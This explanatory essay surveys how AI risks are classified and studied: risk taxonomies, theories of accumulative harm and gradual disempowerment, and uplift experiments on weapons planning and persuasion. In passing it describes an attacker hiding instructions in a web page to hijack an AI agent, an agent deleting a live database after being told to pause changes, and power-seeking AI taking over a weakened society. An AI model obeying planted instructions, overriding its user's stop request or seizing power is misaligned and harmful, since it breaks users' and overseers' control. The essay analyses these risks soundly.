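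The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February 2026, a year after the first edition. More than 100 independent experts contributed, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations. They ask whether a risk comes from deliberate misuse, from a failure of the system or from the spread of AI through society, which gives three classes:

- **Malicious use** covers criminal content such as scams and sexual deepfakes, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
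- **Malfunctions** cover unreliable systems and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.
- **Systemic risks** cover effects on the labour market and on people's ability to make their own choices.

In the EU AI Act, unlike in the report, "systemic" refers to risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. If a terrorist killed thousands of people with a pathogen that a model had helped design, the harm would fall under malicious use in the report but could be systemic under the Act.

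"Systemic" is also narrower than "structural". In the report, a systemic risk results from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy. The nuclear crisis that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe could begin with a few military systems in two countries, so it is structural but not systemic by this definition. The definition depends on how widely people use AI, so it brings exposure into a scheme that otherwise sorts by cause. Theories of accumulative risk and polycrisis describe in more detail how such harms build up and combine.

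The report places dependence on AI in two of its classes. It covers dependence under malicious use, in the part on manipulation, although it notes that dependence arises unintentionally. It also lists dependence under systemic risks, because tens of millions of people use companion apps and a small minority of users show signs of growing lonelier and withdrawing from other people. The report acknowledges that its categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

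This is the most clearly current of the four schemes. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares frameworks for identifying AI risks, including this one, the EU AI Act, NIST's risk framework and version 3.0 (September 2026) of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The Chinese framework distinguishes endogenous, application and derivative risks. As the names suggest, these are roughly risks within the technology, risks from using it and knock-on effects.

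The World Internet Conference sorts risks by impact instead of using any of these divisions. It lists five areas: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and catastrophic and existential risks. However, this list still mixes in causes. "Misuse" is a cause and "catastrophic" is a degree of severity, so a case in which AI helped a terrorist make a weapon could belong in either area. The conference's experts assign each risk to an area by its primary impact, while accepting that one incident often involves several areas.

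### How the MIT repository collects and codes risks

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and partner institutions, reviews existing schemes and counts the causes they name. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 documents, each of which proposes a classification of AI risks. In the public version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, anyone can search the risks and see the documents they came from.

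On 4 April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers. They also followed references and citations and asked experts for suggestions. This produced 17,288 unique records. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts with ASReview, a program that learns from reviewers' choices and shows them the most promising records first. A bug caused it to rank a paper the team already considered essential several thousand places too low, so they switched to another model, which found the paper almost immediately. They stopped when 50 records in a row were irrelevant and other conditions were met, having screened 7,945 records and left 9,343 unscreened.

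The team read 91 documents in full and kept 43. By December 2025 they had added 31 more that experts, authors and website visitors recommended. Experts had also recommended nine of the first 43, so 40 of the 74 documents came from recommendations. These recommendations probably make the collection more complete, but they also make it depend on who knows about the project.

They looked only for broad classifications in English and excluded commentaries, book chapters, and documents about a single sector or kind of risk. The collection includes the schemes of Critch and Russell and of Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, but not Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay. The overview by Hendrycks and his co-authors had 225 citations on Google Scholar in November 2025. Critch and Russell's paper was not among the 20 most cited documents in the collection.

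Slattery and colleagues needed two classifications, because some documents describe how risks arise and others describe the resulting harms. For the causes, they started from a scheme that Roman Yampolskiy published in 2016. It has eight pathways, divided by when an AI system becomes dangerous (before or after deployment) and why (on purpose, by mistake, because of its environment, or independently, from within the system itself). For example, using a language model to write fake news for political gain falls under "after deployment, on purpose".

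Critch and Russell objected that Yampolskiy's scheme leaves out some harms. It assumes that a system's creators share one intention, but a harm can come from several systems that different people built for different purposes.

Slattery and colleagues changed the scheme for another reason, which was that many of the risks they had collected didn't fit it. They coded a sample, revised the categories and repeated this for three rounds. Their final *causal taxonomy* has three factors:

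- **Entity:** whether a decision or action by humans or by an AI system causes the risk.
- **Intent:** whether the risk is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing:** whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

Each factor also has an "other" class. The taxonomy separates entity from intent, so coders can record that an AI system caused a harm intentionally. Yampolskiy's scheme could not distinguish such harms from other dangers that arise within a system.

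To classify harms, the team expanded a six-area classification of language model risks that Laura Weidinger and her colleagues published in 2022. The most common risks that didn't fit those areas concerned safety failures, security weaknesses and competition between developers. The resulting *domain taxonomy* has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains | One of them |
|---|---|---|
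| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | 2 | Attacks on weaknesses in AI systems |
| Misinformation | 2 | Loss of a shared sense of reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | Overreliance and unsafe use |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | Competitive dynamics |
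| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | Multi-agent risks |

The domains include causes and conditions as well as harms. "Malicious actors" are a cause, and so is competition between developers, which Hendrycks and his co-authors treat as one of their four main causes. Another subdomain, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", is a condition that makes many harms possible.

Other projects have built on these taxonomies, including MIT's own tracker of AI incidents and a Delphi study in which experts ranked the 24 subdomains. Subdomain names are more reliable than numbers for comparing such work, because 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons in the paper but fraud on the website, and 4.3 is the reverse.

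### What the counts show

The team coded 1,480 of the 1,725 risks, or 86 per cent, by cause. Most of the others were too vague or did not fit the team's definition of a risk. The shares in the March 2026 version are as follows.

| Factor | Share of coded risks |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

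The most common combination, at 18 per cent of the coded risks, is an intentional human act after deployment, which is what most people mean by misuse. Another 14 per cent are unintentional acts by an AI system after deployment, the typical accident. About two thirds of the risks do not fit neatly into either category.

This gives only weak support to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's view that misuse and accidents leave a lot out. The remaining two-thirds include many risks whose cause the source did not make clear, and 8 per cent are coded "other" for all three factors. The taxonomy also has no class for structural risks, so it doesn't show what share they make up. A risk from competition between companies could be coded "human" or "other", depending on how its author described it.

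The "other" classes combine two situations. For timing, the coders used "other" when a source didn't state when the risk occurs, and also when it clearly described a risk that occurs both before and after deployment, such as the electricity that generative models consume. A quarter of the risks have this code, and the published share doesn't show how many are unclear and how many occur at both stages.

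In the domain taxonomy, the coders handled overlap the opposite way, by assigning each risk to its single most relevant subdomain. A risk about AI-written disinformation could count as misinformation or as the work of malicious actors, but it adds to only one total. The totals are therefore easy to add up, but they understate how many risks relate to each subject.

All these figures count entries in documents. An entry can be a broad category or one of its subcategories, so authors who divide a subject more finely add more to the totals. Related documents can also contribute similar entries. For example, the collection includes three papers with similar classifications that have Weidinger as first author.

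The counts therefore reflect what authors write about and how finely they divide it, not how often a harm happens or how bad it is. Slattery and colleagues state that they did not record likelihood, severity or interactions between risks. Hundreds of entries about biased chatbots, for example, would not add up to the harm of a single pandemic. Similarly, the 62 per cent for risks after deployment does not mean that 62 per cent of the harm happens then.

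Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the causal taxonomy to choose measures, such as mandatory training for risks that come from human decisions and technical standards for risks that come from AI systems. Matching measures to causes in this way is reasonable, but it would be a mistake to judge how much effort a cause deserves by its share of the risks.

The counts are more useful for finding gaps. The average document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none covers more than 20. Only 7 per cent of the documents discuss risks from several AI systems interacting, and only 3 per cent discuss the welfare of AI systems. A low share is a reason to look into a risk, but it doesn't prove that authors have overlooked it. They may consider it unimportant, or it may be too recent for older documents to cover. A company can also use the 24 subdomains as a checklist, where the number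 of entries doesn't matter.

The reliability of the coding is unknown. One person coded each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary. The 91 per cent agreement reported in the paper comes from a practice round in which two reviewers decided whether to include 23 documents and agreed on 21. It doesn't measure agreement on whether a risk comes from humans or from AI. Slattery and colleagues recommend testing the taxonomies with outside coders but have not yet done so.

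Disagreement seems likely, because the coders had to follow each author's wording. For example, a hiring system might discriminate because its developers trained it on poor data. The risk would be coded as coming from humans before deployment if the author wrote that the developers chose bad data, but from AI after deployment if the author wrote that the system makes biased decisions. AI's lead over humans, 42 per cent to 38, amounts to about 60 of the 1,480 risks, so it would disappear if a second coder moved about 30 of them from AI to humans. No plausible amount of recoding would reverse the difference in timing, 62 per cent to 13.

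### Combining cause and mechanism

The table sorts each harm both by its cause (misuse, malfunction or structure) and by the way AI changes the risk. The first two causes follow the International AI Safety Report. The third follows Zwetsloot and Dafoe, because the report's term, "systemic", already implies wide use.

| Cause | Amplified existing hazard | Exposure-driven risk | New hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
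| Misuse | Criminals use cloned voices to impersonate senior officials | Swindlers use AI to write to people in languages they don't speak themselves | An attacker hides instructions in a web page and takes over a visitor's AI agent |
| Malfunction | Coding assistants produce flawed software faster than people can check it | A popular chatbot gives the same slightly wrong health advice to millions of people | An agent deletes a company's database after its user has asked it to pause changes |
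| Structure | States that fear for their nuclear forces feel more pressure to strike first | Nearly all employers screen applicants with the same software, so those it rejects can't find work anywhere | Automated companies trade mainly with one another and stop serving people |

Some of these examples are real. The World Internet Conference reports that since April 2025 the FBI has documented messages that use cloned voices of officials, and that an agent on a coding platform deleted a live business database in July 2025. The hiring software and the automated companies come from fictional stories by Critch and Russell. In the hiring story, the software predicts who is likely to be arrested. Some of the innocent people it rejects turn to theft because they can't find work, and their arrests then seem to confirm the predictions.

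Every cell has an example, so the cause of a harm doesn't determine its mechanism. Misuse can make an old crime more common, as with the cloned voices, or create a kind of attack that could not exist without AI, as with the hidden instructions.

The table's rows and columns are probably not statistically independent, because some combinations are likely to be much more common than others. Criminals wanted money and secrets long before AI, so most misuse probably amplifies existing hazards. If the table used the International AI Safety Report's systemic risks instead of structural ones, more of that row would fall under exposure by definition. The MIT repository can't be used to test these guesses, because its taxonomies don't record whether AI worsened a harm, spread it or created it.

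Sorting risks by cause helps identify who has to act or be stopped, while sorting them by mechanism helps identify what kind of measure could work. Impersonation with cloned voices and instructions hidden in web pages are both misuse, and in both cases the police can look for the attacker. Calling back on a known number works against cloned voices, as it does against earlier kinds of impersonation, but it does nothing against hidden instructions. To counter those, the developer has to limit what an agent may do with the text it reads.

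Harms with the same mechanism can also require action from different people. The multilingual fraud and the wrong health advice are both serious mainly because they reach so many people, so reducing that reach would help with both. The chatbot's developer can correct the advice for all users at once and has good reason to do so. Email providers, telephone companies and banks have to limit the reach of the fraud, because the swindlers have no reason to do it themselves.

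## Theories of how AI harms accumulate, spread and combine

Sorting harms by cause or mechanism treats them separately. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that harms that society can manage one at a time could together become catastrophic, because each one leaves society less able to deal with the next. They are mainly concerned with existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's prospects.

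### Decisive and accumulative risk

Discussions of existential risk from AI usually involve a single abrupt, large-scale catastrophe. In the best-known thought experiment, someone tells a superintelligent system to make paperclips, and it takes over the world's resources to make as many as possible. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this kind of risk *decisive* and contrasts it with *accumulative* risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some further event makes it collapse.

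Her argument for accumulative risk has four steps:

1. Different AI systems cause limited disruptions in different areas, such as the economy, politics and the military.
2. These areas depend on one another, so the disruptions spread and make one another worse.
3. As the damage builds up, society becomes less able to correct itself.
4. Eventually a shock that society could once have absorbed causes a collapse from which it never recovers.

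Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Financial markets crash, people riot, and because of disinformation they trust one another too little to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

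The story shows how the four steps could fit together, but it isn't evidence that they will. Most of the harms in it are existing hazards made worse, and none would be existential by itself, so an analyst who assessed them separately could rate each one as serious but survivable.

A hypothetical example shows how the damage could build up. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience, and each year AI disruptions remove 8 points while repairs restore 6. After 20 years, it would have 60 points left. A shock that removes 60 points would then cause it to collapse, although the same shock at the start would have left it with 40. Blaming the collapse on the shock alone would overlook the damage from the previous 20 years.

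If everyday harms such as discrimination and surveillance can accumulate into a catastrophe, researchers can't neatly separate them from existential risks, though many still do. In a 2023 interview, for example, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that the ethical concerns of the researcher Timnit Gebru were not "existentially serious". The distinction between decisive and accumulative risk also affects what governments should do. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find.

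### Polycrisis

A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact, so that together they do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, asks whether AI could cause one. He assumes that no single government or company will dominate the world in the coming decades, that change will be slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent will pursue a goal as limitlessly as the paperclip maker. These assumptions exclude the usual decisive scenarios at the outset. His argument then has three premises:

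- **Harms:** AI will cause several different kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents, unemployment, and concentrated wealth and power.
- **Interaction:** these harms will make one another much worse.
- **Catastrophe:** the combined harm will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

To support the second premise, Bales could have gone through the harms in pairs. For example, people who feel shut out by inequality may be easier to deceive with disinformation. He relies mainly on a more general mechanism, which is that some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with all the others. This could happen in four ways:

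- Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest and weaken the state, especially when people who can't join the elite try to overthrow it.
- Dealing with harm uses up money, staff and attention. At the peaks of the Covid pandemic, the UK's health systems had little capacity left for anything else.
- Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power to act have less reason to do so.
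- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problems are.

The model can include this effect by having repairs restore 6 per cent of the remaining resilience each year, instead of a fixed 6 points. Nothing changes in the first year, but repairs then shrink as resilience falls, and the 60-point shock becomes fatal after 14 years instead of 20.

Bales describes three routes from there to catastrophe. A few people, companies or states could gain extreme and lasting power. Competition could push organisations to hand most decisions to AI systems that pursue narrow interests or poor measures of success, such as economic output without regard to wellbeing. Or power-seeking AI could take over, which would be easier in a society that had already given AI a lot of power and could no longer organise resistance. This last route combines Kasirzadeh's two types of risk, because slow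 damage makes a sudden takeover easier.

The argument seems to need states to be too weak to deal with the harms, yet strong enough for a dictator to control everyone. Bales replies that some states could weaken while others grow stronger, or that a weak state could fall to a coup whose leaders then use AI to tighten their control. This is coherent, but it adds steps to the scenario, any of which could fail to happen.

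The premise about interaction is the best supported of the three, because strained institutions do cope badly with new problems. The premise about catastrophe is much weaker, and Bales calls any argument for it speculative. He also deliberately leaves out the benefits of AI and the interactions that would reduce harm. A dramatic accident, for instance, might lead to regulation that prevents other harms. These omissions are reasonable when looking for ways that things could go wrong, but they mean the argument can't show how likely a polycrisis is, and Bales claims only that one is plausible enough to study.

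### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe an accumulative catastrophe that needs no final shock. People slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if each AI system does what its users ask. The argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
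2. People keep them that way by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also because these systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Failures spread from one system to another, for example when companies use their wealth to influence the law.
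6. In the end, people may be unable to command resources or influence what happens to them, and some may not be able to survive.

The second step depends on facts about today's economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US economic output, and for over a century about 60 per cent of output has gone to labour. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and people would have less power as consumers unless governments redistributed the income.

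For states, Kulveit and colleagues use the example of countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxpayers and can therefore ignore them more easily. The comparison is useful but incomplete. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive this kind of income. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, and AI could replace them in those roles too.

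Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a basic income, but have less and less say in what the economy produces or how the state governs. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Ordinary economic statistics could look excellent in both cases.

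*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a simpler path to the absolute form, in which capable AI comes into wide use, takes over paid work and leaves people unable to afford what they need to survive. Many protective measures, such as making sure people who lose their jobs still have enough to live on, would therefore come late in the path.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, if the state distributes the wealth that AI creates, citizens depend on the state while the state no longer depends on their taxes. The payments would solve an economic problem but would also give the government more power over the people who receive them. An analyst who treated job loss and the decline of democracy as separate risks could easily recommend the payments without noticing this shift in power.

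### What a list of hazards leaves out

Research on other global catastrophes has a similar gap. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) observe that researchers usually look for a single origin, such as a supervolcano or a nuclear war, and a clear path from there to extinction. Liu and colleagues consider this focus too narrow and want researchers to also study vulnerabilities and exposures, as disaster researchers do for floods.

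In Kasirzadeh's story, the cyberattack is the hazard that starts the collapse. The exposure is the power supply of three continents, and the vulnerabilities include unstable markets and widespread distrust. A list of hazards might include the cyberattack but would not explain why this one ended in war.

*Governing Boring Apocalypses* also warns that efforts to reduce hazards could make humanity more susceptible in other ways. If a government allowed only one closely guarded company to offer powerful AI, fewer criminals would get access to it. But every hospital and bank would rely on the same supplier, so a single fault could disrupt them all.

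In 2020 Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg classified extinction risks by how a catastrophe starts (its *origin*), how it becomes global (*scaling*) and how it reaches everyone (the *endgame*). Each stage has its own defence. People can prevent the catastrophe from starting, respond before it becomes global, or make sure that some communities could survive even a global disaster.

The stages help show why a harm can matter even if it never starts a catastrophe. Suppose a disaster has a 10 per cent chance of starting, a 20 per cent chance of then becoming global, and a 5 per cent chance of then killing everyone. The overall risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent. If distrust and bad government double each of the last two probabilities, the risk rises to 0.4 per cent. A list of possible starting events would omit distrust and bad government, although they account for three quarters of the risk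 in this example.

The stages suit decisive risks better than gradual disempowerment, which has no clear beginning and could be permanent without killing anyone. Vulnerability is a more useful concept for gradual disempowerment, because people become easier to harm as fewer institutions need them.

Academic writing on AI describes many of these slower risks. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature on risks large enough to affect whole societies or economies. They searched three databases and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 after removing duplicates. Three researchers independently screened all 1,452, and the team then examined 112 of them more thoroughly and kept 86.

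From the documents they reviewed, Uuk and colleagues identified 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources that contribute to them. The categories include loss of control, economic disruption, environmental damage, warfare and irreversible social change. The sources include competition between developers, dependence on a few providers, and the difficulty of noticing harm that develops slowly. They conclude that systemic risks rarely have a single source and usually accumulate, more like climate change than a sudden accident.

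That conclusion describes how academics write about these risks. Uuk and colleagues did not judge whether any of the risks were plausible. Many of the documents had not been peer reviewed, and the team read them quickly for this first version. Kasirzadeh also co-authored the review, so it is not independent support for her hypothesis. The review's separation of risks from sources is still useful, because a regulator can act on a source, such as dependence on one provider, without knowing which harm it will cause first.

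### Thresholds, recovery and resistance

One objection to the accumulative hypothesis is that many civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more closely connected than any earlier one, citing Covid's disruption of economies and supply chains everywhere. This connectedness explains how a collapse could spread worldwide, but not why it would be permanent. Most economies and supply chains recovered from the pandemic, so the example also counts against the claim that recovery would be impossible, which is the least supported part of the hypothesis.

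The hypothesis also depends on society crossing critical thresholds, but Kasirzadeh leaves setting them to later work. Kulveit and colleagues likewise list tipping points as an open research question. Without defined thresholds, the hypothesis is hard to refute. If society copes with a crisis, a supporter can say society hasn't reached the threshold yet, and Kasirzadeh's diagram allows for temporary recoveries.

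A related objection is that such complex effects may be impossible to track. She answers it by calling for better monitoring and computer simulations. Monitoring could detect declining resilience, but it can't show that a threshold is approaching unless someone has a rough idea of where it is.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes the most detailed published case that societies would resist. Jedlička argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team describe feedback that makes the risks worse but leave out feedback that would slow them. People form opinions about new technology, organise and fight back, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on AI. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, for example, may absorb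 job losses better because it has stronger social protection.

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions redirect AI's development. This could happen before AI reaches any technical milestone, because people may act on what they expect AI to do.

In the model, resistance and reform would appear as growing repairs. If repairs start at 6 points a year and increase by 0.2 points every year, they match the damage in the eleventh year, and resilience never falls below 89. The dispute is therefore largely about whether repairs grow or shrink as the damage accumulates, and the historical examples don't settle it. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

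Kulveit and colleagues had already given reasons to doubt that resistance would succeed. Companies and countries that hold back on AI may lose out to those that don't, and a state with AI-powered police and surveillance could stop protests before they had any effect. These reasonable points apply best late in the process. People have more power now than they would then, because workers can still strike and citizens' taxes still matter, so whether resistance works may depend on when it happens.

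Jedlička overstates one part of his criticism, because Kasirzadeh does mention stabilising feedback, though only briefly and as something that could fail near a threshold. Jedlička concedes that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. His objection is strong against the claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but weaker against the claim that it is possible. It also offers limited comfort, since the conflicts he expects could themselves do great harm.

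### What would count against each theory

The table lists observations that would count against each theory, inferred from its premises rather than proposed as tests by the theorists. Classifications such as origin, scaling and endgame make no predictions, so they can be judged only by how useful they are.

| Theory | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Decisive risk | Highly capable AI systems repeatedly get the chance to seize resources, and people or rival systems stop them every time |
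| Accumulative risk | AI disruptions increase for many years, but societies recover from shocks as quickly as before |
| Polycrisis | Countries with more AI-driven inequality and disinformation handle cyberattacks and accidents as well as similar countries with less |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI does most of the work, but governments and companies respond to people's wishes as much as before |
| Social resistance | AI eliminates many jobs, and protests are rare or don't change how companies use it |

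Decisive risk is the hardest to test, because years without a catastrophe do not rule out a future one. To test accumulative risk, researchers would have to choose their measures in advance, such as how long hospitals take to restore services after a cyberattack, because supporters of the theory could otherwise dismiss any recovery as temporary. A test of polycrisis would need to compare countries with similar wealth and institutions, because poor countries may have both more inequality and weaker defences for reasons unrelated to AI.

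Gradual disempowerment has the most concrete proposals for measurement. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation. Increases in these figures would show that AI is doing more, but not necessarily that people have lost influence. A business owner who lets AI choose her suppliers may still get what she wants. Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring how well democratic processes influence outcomes, which would track human influence more directly. If voters could still change policy after most tax revenue came from AI, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

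## Controlled experiments on how much AI adds to existing hazards

Researchers can already test whether AI amplifies an existing hazard by measuring uplift, which is how much better people with AI do than a control group without it. This is a smaller question than those raised by theories about slow collapse, which may take decades to test.

Without a comparison group, an impressive result can mislead. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) asked people with little scientific training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Specialists rated the instructions in 69 per cent of the AI-assisted chemical plans as expert-level or better. But the chemical plans did not meet the study's standard for uplift, because they were not sufficiently better than plans by people who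 had only an ordinary search engine.

The 527 participants were split into three groups. One group planned with a search engine on the first day and revised the plan with AI on the second. Another had only the search engine, and the third used AI from the start. Gupta and colleagues based their standard on the weapons thresholds in companies' safety rules. An improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the rating scale, both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The developer then added safeguards, and a repeat test found no uplift above the threshold.

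This is a strict standard, so failing to meet it doesn't prove that AI made no difference. No group revised its plans without AI, so the extra day may explain some of the improvement in the revised plans. Nobody carried out the plans, so the ratings are specialists' estimates of what would work.

### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out what a full comparison should include. It covers open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Once people have copies, the developer can't take the model back or easily see what they do with it. Critics feared that this would help criminals. Because much of what open models offered was already available elsewhere, the paper focuses on their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models, web search and other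 existing tools.

Their framework has six steps. They apply it to sexual images that people make of others without consent:

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, the people likely to commit it and their resources. Here they are mostly individuals or online groups targeting people they know or public figures.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** People made such images with Photoshop long before open models, and a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020.
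3. **Describe the existing defences.** Online platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit organisation coordinates removals between them.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Users can adapt an open model to produce images of a particular person, which takes less skill than Photoshop. Several real cases had already caused harm.
5. **Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.** The models run on a laptop or phone, so stopping their spread isn't feasible. Platforms can still act against the images and against models that someone has adapted for this purpose.
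6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Even if future models have strong safeguards, people can keep misusing the old ones, and encrypted or anonymous services may escape moderation.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case. They applied the same steps to software that searches for security flaws and judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers had used automated tools for years, and defenders could use the new ones to find and fix flaws first. They also knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully automated the search with open models.

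Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the framework and found six incomplete. None of the six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk, though that doesn't necessarily make them wrong. Kapoor and colleagues think this partly explains the dispute over open models, because researchers had examined different steps and made different assumptions. Someone who looks at what a model can produce may be more alarmed than someone who looks at defenses such as spam filters and police powers.

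The framework works only for kinds of misuse that an analyst can already name, so it suits amplified hazards better than new ones. It also doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks. Experiments can help with the fourth step.

### Novices in the laboratory and at the computer

Biological weapons are a hard case for that step because models can answer difficult biology questions, but a novice must also be able to do the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do such work in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Three of their five tasks formed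 a core sequence that models part of the work of producing a virus. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

Four people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal, so the difference is not evidence that AI hindered people.

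The trial is also weak evidence that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish. The tasks proved much harder than expected, and so few people finished that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

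After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model to get more from the data. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from about a quarter fewer successes to more than two and a half times as many. The trial therefore neither shows nor rules out amplification, although it makes a very large effect on a typical task unlikely for the models and users tested.

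The AI group did slightly better on other measures. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the others completed each step in 21 cases. In one task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference close to statistical significance. But the study included several tasks, and a gap that large could easily appear in one of them by chance.

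During the trial, participants with AI came to find it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Watching someone handle equipment may teach a beginner more than reading instructions, and a beginner may not notice when the instructions are wrong.

AI helped much more with tasks on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biological security, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with them, which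 suggests that the novices were not using them as effectively as they could have.

This experiment was less tightly controlled than the laboratory trial. Ten people without a scientific or technical background did most of the written problems, alternating between working with and without AI, and another 47 with programming experience usually did one task each. But the effect is too large to dismiss for that reason. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) compares the two results and suggests that AI may provide much more uplift for digital analysis than for physical work.

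The ratios of 1.42 and 4.16 measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much more danger AI adds to work done at a computer. Better answers increase the risk only if a lack of answers was holding an attacker back. Hong and colleagues didn't test whether people could obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which could stop a novice before any of the tested skills mattered.

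Both experiments used models from mid-2025, and the September 2026 review still cites the laboratory trial as evidence on physical work. People could get more help from newer models, or with more practice in using them. Safeguards could reduce that help, and Hong and colleagues used models without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. But in the computer study, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

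### AI against expert persuaders

The evidence for persuasion is much clearer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, funded the work. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both from 2026.

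In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message, and rated their agreement again. Each person was randomly assigned to a human persuader or an AI system and wasn't told which. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics, to measure how much ratings change without any attempt at persuasion.

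Most of the human persuaders could win up to £1,000, and the debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They also chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table gives the effects in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
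| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

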